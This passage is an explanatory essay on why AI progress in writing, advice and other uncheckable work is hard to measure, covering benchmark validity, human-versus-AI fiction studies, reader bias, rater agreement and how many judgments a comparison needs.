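# Measuring AI progress in writing, advice and other work that has no checkable right answer

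## Why some AI abilities are hard to measure

Researchers and companies usually report progress in artificial intelligence as test scores. Tests work well for arithmetic, programming and other work with a checkable answer, but much less well for other things people use AI to write, such as a short story, a reply to someone in distress or a plan for a struggling shop.

The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that produce text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic training step, in which the model receives a passage with the last word missing and has to supply that word. Repeating this step an enormous number of times produces a program that can continue almost any text. Further training turns it into a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that responds to requests.

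A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it and a metric that turns performance into a number. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. A designer can get any of these parts wrong. Good problems may be scored too crudely, and exact scoring doesn't help if the problems don't test the intended ability.

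Every benchmark also has a ceiling, the point at which it can no longer register improvement. Two models that solve every problem in GSM8K get the same score, even if one is far better. By January 2025 AI systems had matched human performance on long-standing tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that it had become difficult to create a durable benchmark. When answers can be checked, evaluators usually respond by writing harder questions, though even this is becoming laborious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently had to add much longer tasks to its main test suite. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

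Scores for poems may be limited by the reader's ability to judge them. Someone who can tell a clumsy poem from a competent one may not be able to tell when a poem is better than competent. That reader's scores will stop rising once the poems are competent, even if the poems keep improving, and using harder questions won't fix this.

### Verifiable tasks

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that counts the days between two dates. A programmer can write unit tests for it, which are small scripts that run the program on inputs with known answers and compare the results. Given 1 February 2024 and 1 March 2024, the program must return 29, because 2024 was a leap year. A few dozen cases like this, some aimed at common mistakes, show within a second whether the program works, and running them again gives the same result.

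Suppose someone asks an AI for an eight-line poem about a flooded village. A script can only count the lines and check the rhymes. In *AI came for work that is easy to grade*, Neely (2026) reports that Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, contrasts code, which passes or fails its tests, with poetry, which a grader can mark for its form but not for whether it is any good.

Writing the date program is a verifiable task, meaning someone can check the result easily and reliably against a fixed standard. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test tasks, sets a strict version of this requirement. The checking program must be almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions, and it should run hundreds of times without a failure. As a rule of thumb, if two experts each write a checker from the task description, any answer that passes one checker should pass the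 other. Two programmers could do this for the date program, but two poets would agree only on how to check a poem's length, not its quality. The guide tells task writers to reject subjective requests, such as "make this game more fun".

Verifiability is a matter of degree. A task becomes less verifiable as checking the answer gets slower, more expensive or less certain. Even within mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates answers that a simple rule can grade from answers that need reasoning to grade, since two formulas may look different and still be equal.

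An easy way to check answers helps people find a correct one among many attempts, as well as score the model. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds only one time in twenty will produce at least one correct answer in a hundred attempts about 99.4 percent of the time. A checker makes that answer easy to find. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that without a checker, taking a majority vote among the attempts soon stops helping, because the model cannot separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones. If a model writes a hundred drafts of the flooded-village poem, someone has to read them all to find the best one.

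### Why a check may be missing

Fiction has no checkable right answer because readers disagree about what is good. One reader may want a fast-moving plot and another sentences worth rereading, so a story that delights one may bore the other. Liu, in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, doubts that readers share a set of criteria that researchers have yet to find, because the qualities people want vary widely and often conflict. Readers also know some kinds of fiction better than others. When OpenAI's chief executive published a sample of a new model's metafiction (fiction about writing fiction), Liu had trouble judging it, having read little metafiction and disliked most of it.

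Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement between raters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* treats it as noise in the signal a model learns from. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects to this approach in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, citing an experiment in which people disagreed about simple summaries as much as 35 percent of the time. The researchers used that rate to justify replacing human judges with language models, but Gwern thinks it should have made them doubt that there is one human preference to predict. Some disagreement is surely noise, because raters get tired and misread things, but the objection is persuasive for fiction. If half of all readers dislike ornate prose however well it is written, a model that becomes much better at ornate prose may barely gain in a poll of all readers, even though the other half would notice the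 improvement at once.

People mostly agree that good counselling or personal advice leaves the person feeling better or leads to a decision that turns out well. But the results appear weeks after the chat ends, when no researcher is observing the person. And if someone follows advice to leave a job, nobody can see how the year would have gone had they stayed. Scientific judgment can also be hard to measure, because it may take years to learn whether a new line of research was a good choice.

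Long reports are hard to grade because checking them takes a lot of expert time. A forty-page report on the heat pump market consists largely of true-or-false statements that a specialist could check. If it contains two hundred of them and each takes five minutes, checking one report by one model takes nearly seventeen hours, and a benchmark needs many reports from many models. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the same problem in healthcare and business, where evaluators have to rely on expert readers or on model judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. An answer key can make later checks quick in some cases, but a key for the heat pump report would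 cover only the claims its writer foresaw.

More money would help with some of these difficulties. It could pay for experts' time and for someone to contact counselling clients again after six months, but it would not make readers of fiction agree more. Much everyday work also combines the difficulties. For example, a business plan takes an expert a day to assess, experts will disagree about it, and the business succeeds or fails two years later.

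Persuasion is a partial exception, because researchers can measure whether an essay changed people's minds without judging how well it argues, which is a matter of opinion. People rate their agreement with a statement, say from 0 to 100, then read the essay or talk with the model, and rate the statement again. A comparison group that reads about something unrelated shows how far ratings drift on their own. But this method measures only part of what makes an argument good. A change recorded minutes later may fade within a month, and a false argument can be as persuasive as a sound one.

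### Opinions, proxy tests and outcome measures

When work has no checkable right answer, researchers rely on three kinds of measure. The most common is a judge's opinion of how good an output is, or which of two outputs is better. The judge may be a novelist, a casual website user or an AI model. Opinions are popular because they can be collected for any kind of work, but they measure the judge's impression of the output, and a judge may prefer a pleasant reply to a useful one.

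A proxy test scores an easier task in place of a quality that is hard to score, on the assumption that the two go together. For creativity, a common choice is the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or model names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. As *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) explains, a computer then places each word in a numerical map of meanings and averages the distances between all the pairs. The procedure is fast, cheap and repeatable, but the score is useful only if it tracks creativity.

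An outcome measure records what happened to the person the work was meant to help, such as a change in a patient's symptoms, a voter's opinion or a shop's profits. It comes closest to what people care about, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and symptoms and profits change for many reasons unrelated to the model.

All of these raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test things like personality that they could not observe directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Someone who reads the benchmark score as a measure of general skill in calculation will be misled, even though the answer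 key is correct, because the score does not predict how a model copes with larger numbers, which the models of the time struggled with.

The same doubt applies to the ten nouns. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would also be far apart in meaning, with no creativity involved. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses such random lists as a comparison, along with a "cheating" strategy based on knowledge of how the scoring works, to check whether the test is valid.

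Existing benchmarks mostly test work that has checkable right answers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1 percent used model judges and 13.0 percent used human ratings. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, even though most of the benchmarks tested work with right answers.

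### The puzzle

Scores in mathematics and coding have risen steeply. METR rates each task by how long people need to finish it. On its original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Users noticed the change too. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight remembers the models of 2024 as "toys" and sums up early 2026 as "holy god".

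Gwern counted creativity among the weakest points of the 2024 models, and as the area where users' opinions differed most from the benchmarks. Complaints about AI writing continued in 2026. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes a growing sense that AI language is getting harder to understand. The study behind that post, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), found that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, such as rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs, although the effect was smaller in essays and differed between models. *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* (Fogarty, November 2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator believes it is. A blog and a newsletter are weak evidence of what users in general think, and the study dealt only with readability,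 which is one part of good writing.

There is even less evidence on advice and judgment, but it suggests the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

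Models appear to have improved less at prose and advice than at proofs and programs. This lag may be real, perhaps because, as Wei argues, developers can most easily train a model on what they can check. Or it may be a measurement artifact, with models improving at both while votes, rubrics and creativity tests miss the gains in prose and advice. Both explanations could be partly true. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that models lack a training signal for abilities such as social reasoning and emotional intelligence, and that current benchmarks largely fail to measure those abilities. One way to test the two explanations would be to give unlabelled stories from a 2024 model and a 2026 model to readers who can tell good writing from very good writing. They should find only a modest difference if the lag is real, and a large one if the routine scores have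 missed the improvement.

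## Comparing AI writing with human writing: texts, opponents and readers

In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request without knowing who or what wrote them. Asking readers to choose between unlabelled stories from two models would be an example. Most published experiments on AI writing compare a model with human writers instead of an older model, and their results differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how researchers design the experiments. They choose the length and kind of text, the human writers, the readers, whether the model works from instructions alone or gets extra training, and what to tell readers about who wrote each text.

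### Imitating fifty authors

In an unusually thorough experiment, described in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of each of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. The people were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. The outline summarised a real passage by that author, so nobody had to invent a plot.

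The researchers tested the models under two conditions, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means steering a model through the request alone, and the researchers gave these instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen texts. For this, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the passage that the contest would use. Training a model and generating as much raw text as a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

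The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific, a site where researchers find participants. In some comparisons, readers chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the imitation that came closer to its voice. Three experts and about twenty general readers judged each pair, making 10,920 judgments in all.

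### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers pick the AI passage in 58 percent of comparisons, its odds are 58/42, or about 1.38, and the human passage's odds are 42/58, or about 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a ratio below 1 means readers picked the human passage more often.

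If *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI text wins, this odds ratio equals (*p*/(1 − *p*))². The squaring makes readers' preferences look stronger than they were. For example, a ratio of 0.13 means that the human passage won about 73 percent of the time, or nearly three times as often as the AI passage, though the ratio might suggest about eight times as often. The table gives the main results, with the AI text's share of wins calculated from the odds ratio.

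| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | AI wins on quality | Odds ratio for style | Kappa for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 0.12 |

Experts firmly rejected the prompted text that general readers mildly preferred, and fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. The reversal on quality is less certain than the rejection because it rests on 270 expert judgments. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, so the true share of AI wins could plausibly be from 52 to 63 percent. The two conditions also differ in more than training. The prompted text came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned text came from one model, fine-tuned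 separately for each of 30 authors. Still, the improvement isn't limited to a few authors. With all readers pooled, 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their quality comparisons.

### Why experts and general readers disagreed

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons that the same 28 experts and 131 general readers were required to give for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a passage easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The wording of the question may have widened this gap. Readers were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and a reader who takes that literally will favour smooth prose, which models produce by default.

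The last column of the table gives kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. General readers barely agreed with one another. The researchers attributed this to diverse tastes, but careless reading would also produce low agreement. They excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, although two 400-word passages take more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Carelessness can't explain the general readers' preference for AI text, however, because random choices pull an odds ratio towards 1. If some readers chose at random, the attentive ones preferred the AI text more strongly than the odds ratio of 1.82 suggests.

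Experts usually agreed on the winner when they compared fine-tuned text with human writing (kappa of 0.67). Their 58 percent therefore reflects some fine-tuned passages that clearly beat the human-written ones and others that clearly lost. If the passages had all been about equally good, the experts would have split on each pair.

Clichés account for part of the experts' dislike of prompted text. The researchers ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and found that experts were less likely to choose passages with high scores. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. The density of clichés explained 16.4 percent of the link between Pangram scores and experts' choices in prompted text, but only 1.3 percent after fine-tuning, which is statistically indistinguishable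 from zero. The researchers conclude that the experts' preference reversed because fine-tuning removed such quirks. That is plausible but far from a full explanation, because the analysis explains only about a quarter of the link in prompted text, even with two other features of style included.

### Opponents and kinds of text

The human writers in this contest were talented, and several have since won major fellowships or book contracts. But they were imitating someone else for a modest fee, working from 20 samples and their memory of the author's books. The fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. Such training should help most with imitation, and winning at imitation doesn't show that a model could develop its own voice.

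The researchers regenerated any fine-tuned passage that left out part of the outline or copied the author's text, and they used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. This copy-editing matters when passages are compared on fluency.

Models have done worse when compared with more accomplished writers. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which professional writers assessed complete stories. The AI stories passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than stories by successful professional authors.

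The kind of text also matters. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-written news above human-written news for readability, coverage and the relevance of headlines. Their ratings did not differ significantly for factual accuracy or use of sources. Experts in literary fiction expect things from a passage that a news editor would cut. The students may have liked the AI text, despite their training, because a news report should be clear and complete, the same qualities that general readers rewarded in fiction.

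### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and later tests of prompted models have been much less rigorous. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. They call this independent corroboration, but it supports only their finding about general readers, because people who take a newspaper quiz are not a sample of trained writers.

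PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes how the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence tested a newer model in August 2025. Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog and asked readers to rate each one and guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that Lawrence and three other professional authors wrote four of the stories, ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, and 964 people rated them. The AI stories scored higher on average, and one of them came first. Lawrence (2025) warns that the test was not scientifically rigorous. The raters chose to take part, and with four stories a side, one unusually good or bad story can change the average a lot. The result does suggest that a prompted model can compete with established professionals in pleasing fantasy readers. It doesn't show whether the experts who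 rejected prompted text from 2024 would accept prompted text from 2026.

### What readers believe about the author

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of a text from the effect of its supposed author. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each reader was told that the story was by a person or by an AI, sometimes falsely. Both kinds of story carried both labels, so the researchers could compare human and AI stories under the same label, and compare the two labels on the same kind of story.

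Readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings when they thought a person had written the story, whoever the real author was. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*.

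Other experiments confirm that AI labels lower ratings of creative work. In experiments described in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, readers enjoyed identical text less when they believed that AI was involved. The researchers could not reliably reduce this penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human or presenting the work as a collaboration. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) measured a bias towards supposedly human work of 13.7 percentage points in people and 34.3 points in AI models acting as judges. Evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other. Researchers who use model judges therefore need to hide authorship from them too.

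The penalty for an AI label seems to apply mainly to what people say about creative work, and comparisons of stories record opinions of that kind. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy. Most believed the label they saw, but it had no significant effect on how much their views changed or how accurate they thought the message was. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, Johnson (2025) reports that readers spent as much time and money on a story with an AI label as on one with a human label.

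An unblinded test will therefore underrate AI fiction, and the label could keep a model's scores low even as its writing improves. Removing the label may not be enough, because readers who recognise a model's habits can still guess that AI wrote the text. The experts may have rejected the prompted text because clichés are bad writing, or because the clichés revealed that a machine wrote it and they marked it down for that. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning removed the signs of a machine author along with the clichés. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking experts, after each choice, to guess whether each passage was written by a human or by AI. If experts still rejected the prompted passages they thought were human, they would be objecting to the writing itself.

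### Whether three stories are enough

The 1,682 readers were spread over six stories, or about 280 for each, which is enough to establish how much people like those particular stories. But only three of the stories were by AI, which is a weak basis for a claim about AI stories in general. Even if authorship made no difference to quality, the three AI stories would get the top three ratings one time in twenty by luck. Adding more stories would reduce that chance, but recruiting ten times as many readers would not.

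In an earlier experiment, described in Down To Earth, Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations at the University of Florida, and a co-author also used three ChatGPT stories, with more than 2,000 readers. Those readers generally found the human stories more "transporting", meaning they felt more drawn into them, whereas the Villanova readers found the AI stories more absorbing. ChatGPT may have become a better storyteller between the two experiments, or one of the sets may have contained an unusually strong or weak story. Three AI stories in each experiment are too few to tell which.

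Chakrabarty and colleagues have stronger evidence, with 150 passages from prompted models and 30 from fine-tuned ones. Smaller teams can also include more texts if each one is short. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 Japanese stories, some by AI and some by people working with it.

### Short passages and whole books

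Chakrabarty and colleagues used short passages because they isolate the voice and style that a writer must sustain throughout a book, and because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without help. But 450 words is about half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. A reader of one passage can't judge whether the plot holds together, whether characters change for believable reasons, or whether the writing becomes repetitive. For example, a reader may enjoy a striking simile in one passage but tire of similar ones over thirty pages.

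Research on complete AI novels has only just begun. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings from one such project, in which the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how the researchers accessed it, prompted it and organised the work. A poor novel may therefore reflect a poor working method as well as a weak model. Whole books can also be compared by their sales. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Sales also depend on marketing and reputation, so this doesn't prove that the books were worse, but it is a reason not to assume that a model whose single pages are preferred to human ones can also attract readers to whole books.

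### Measuring progress with these comparisons

General readers may be poor judges of further progress because they began to favor AI text so early. *The AI Fiction Paradox* describes a study by Porter and Machery in which nonexpert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5, a model from the first ChatGPT era, above poems by canonical poets on several qualities. Expert readers chose prompted AI text only about a quarter of the time in 2024, which left much more room for improvement.

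Changing the opponents or the method can also make progress appear where there was none. In the 2024 study of creativity tests, AI lost heavily to professional authors. A year later, experts preferred AI text to the work of trained writers. Side by side, the two results would look like a dramatic improvement, but the opponents had changed from successful professionals to writers near the start of their careers, the texts from complete stories to short imitations, and the method from prompting to fine-tuning. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o lost before fine-tuning and won after it, so the reversal there came from extra training and not from a newer generation of models.

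A fair measure of progress would change only the model. The writing prompts from that experiment are public and the 150 human passages already exist, so researchers could give the same prompts to a 2026 model and ask trained readers to compare each new passage with its human counterpart. At the original rate of $75 for ten quality comparisons, three expert judgments on each pair would cost $3,375.

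## How far judges agree and how many judgments are needed

Repeating the imitation contest with a 2026 model would produce 450 expert judgments, three on each of 150 pairs. Whether that is enough to detect an improvement depends on its size and on how and why the experts disagree.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of stories, each with one story from an older model and one from a newer model.

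| | Judge 2 picks newer | Judge 2 picks older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 picks newer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge 1 picks older | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The judges agree on 75 pairs, but they would often agree even if they never read the stories. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the newer model in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33 percent of pairs and the older one in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18 percent, so they would agree on 51 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

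κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used, extends the idea to larger groups of judges.

Kappas for creative writing tend to be low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappas of 0.27 for coherence and 0.39 for structure among the experts in the 2024 study of creativity tests. Published scales can label the same kappa differently. A medical paper, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, used two scales, and a kappa of 0.67 is "substantial" on one and "moderate" on the other.

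Kappa also depends on how lopsided the choices are, so a large improvement in a model can lower it. Suppose the newer model improves until each judge picks it in 90 of the 100 pairs. Both pick it in 82 pairs and both reject it in 2, so they now agree on 84 pairs instead of 75. But chance agreement has risen to 82 percent, and kappa falls to 0.11. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a more extreme case, in which raters agreed 97 percent of the time on one item and kappa was 0.027.

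### Why a low kappa can accompany a clear preference

Kappa measures whether judges agree about which pairs the newer model wins, and the average preference measures how often it wins overall. If 57 percent of readers preferred the AI passage in every pair, but not the same readers each time, two readers would agree no more often than chance predicts, and kappa would be zero. Any large sample of readers would still put the AI's share close to 57 percent. The general readers in the imitation contest were close to this case, with a kappa of 0.08 and a clear average preference.

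Ratings work in a similar way. If one judge's ratings correlate with another's at *r*, the average of *k* judges has a reliability of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where reliability is the correlation to expect between that average and the average of another *k* judges of the same kind. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, the average of five annotators' creativity ratings had a reliability of only 0.49. Working backwards, two single annotators would correlate at about 0.16, and reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 47 annotators. A reliable average describes the group, though, and may be a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

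### Telling noise from taste

Asking readers the same questions twice can show whether they disagree because of noise or because of lasting differences in taste, which a single round of votes can't. If the disagreement is all noise, readers will contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict each other. If it comes from differences in taste, they will repeat their earlier choices and still disagree with each other.

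Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, then do it again a week later. For the paintings, a woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, but different women's ratings correlated at only about 0.20, so most of the disagreement came from differences in taste. They divided the stable variation into shared taste, meaning that some images appeal more to everyone, and private taste, meaning one person's lasting fondness for a particular image. Among women asked to follow their own taste, private taste made up 74 percent of this variation for paintings and 36 percent for faces. Even with so little shared taste, the average ratings of the paintings had a reliability of 0.92, because each average combined dozens of judges.

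Judgments of chatbot answers appear to be noisier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible. It matters for measuring progress because successive models often differ only slightly.

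If each answer stays in the same position when a pair is shown again, a reader who always picks the one on the left will look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order of repeated pairs, and also included pairs of identical responses to check that people were paying attention.

Judges who rate consistently may still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give the same ratings when asked again, so a disagreement caused by a badly worded question will look like a difference in taste. For some other requests, people have no real opinion to give. One person in the paper's data rated the same exchange of greetings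 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Collecting more judgments helps when judges disagree because of random error. If their tastes differ, more judgments only give a more precise average of conflicting preferences, and it is more useful to report results for each group of readers separately. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader, whose preferences were linked to their expertise. Some researchers instead remove disputed cases. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a writing benchmark that kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three trained annotators scored the same text higher. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the test could miss an improvement that some readers like and others dislike.

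### How random votes shrink a lead

Suppose a new model would win 75 percent of careful votes against an old one, but 60 percent of the votes are random. The random votes split evenly, so the new model's overall win rate is

0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 50% = 60%

Sites that rank models usually turn win rates into ratings. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. The new model's lead should be about 191 points, but the votes put it at about 70. Because some votes are random, even a model that won every careful vote would win only 70 percent overall, which caps its lead over that opponent at 147 points.

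Random votes shrink a model's lead without reversing it on average, so luck can more easily reorder models that are close together. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10 percent of a set of 55,000 votes with random ones. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare unnamed models. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one kept its rank.

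Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real votes are random, but the repeated chatbot comparisons allow a rough guess. People would choose the same side 68 percent of the time if each vote had a one-in-five chance of going against their real preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is the same as 40 percent of votes being random, which would lower a true win rate of 75 percent to 65 percent. The 40 percent figure is probably too high, because some people may have moved only from "slightly better" to "about the same", which also counted as not repeating their choice.

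A constant share of random votes would shrink each model generation's lead in the same way. But if readers guess more often as models improve, because the differences become harder to see, equal improvements in quality will produce smaller and smaller gains in the ratings.

### How many judgments a test needs

A test can miss a real improvement or report one that doesn't exist. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgments, leaving out ties, as approximately

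*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50 percent. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5 percent level and 0.84 for 80 percent power. With these values, *n* is about 1.96/δ². For 90 percent power it is about 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
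| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 265 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 75% | 31 | 42 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. In the random-vote example, the fall from 75 to 60 percent therefore raises that number from about 31 to about 195.

Many comparisons are too small to detect modest gains. With 200 judgments, a test would miss a true win rate of 55 percent about seven times in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the models are equally good. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six pairs, the win rate was within ten points of an even split, and a typical pair among these needed about 500 votes for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The other 28 pairs were easier to separate, but people tracking progress often want to compare neighbouring models, which are more likely to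 be closely matched.

Lee argues that differences are easier to detect with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen by users, because win rates vary less from one question to another. Lee's figures only partly support this. Win rates did vary less on MT-Bench, a fixed set, than on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the questions. But the median margin was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 28.5 points compared with 32.1, and smaller margins are harder to detect.

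### Why some judgments count for less

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. But a reader who dislikes present-tense narration will bring that dislike to every pair, and a weak human passage will lose to its AI rival with most readers. If judgments come in groups of *m*, and two judgments in the same group correlate at ρ, then *n* judgments are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

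independent ones. Taking the experts' kappa of 0.41 as an estimate of ρ, their 450 judgments of prompted text, in groups of three, were worth about 247. A repeat of the same size would have 80 percent power to distinguish a win rate of about 59 percent from an even split, compared with 57 percent if the judgments were independent.

The general readers made 2,850 judgments, 19 on each pair, and agreed much less than the experts. Their ρ was 0.08, so their judgments were equivalent to about 1,170 independent ones. When readers agree less, each extra reader adds more information, because that reader's choice is harder to predict from the others'. However many people read one pair, their judgments can't count for more than 1/ρ independent judgments, so getting more information than that requires new texts. The limit is about 2.4 for the experts and 12.5 for the general readers.

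Judgments by the same reader need a similar allowance, and Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped judgments by reader when they calculated their margins of error. Chatbot Arena users rarely submit the same prompt, and Lee found that overlap between judgments on one prompt had almost no effect there.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise also weakens correlations, which researchers use to check whether an automated test tracks human opinion. If the test and the human ratings have reliabilities *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ, then

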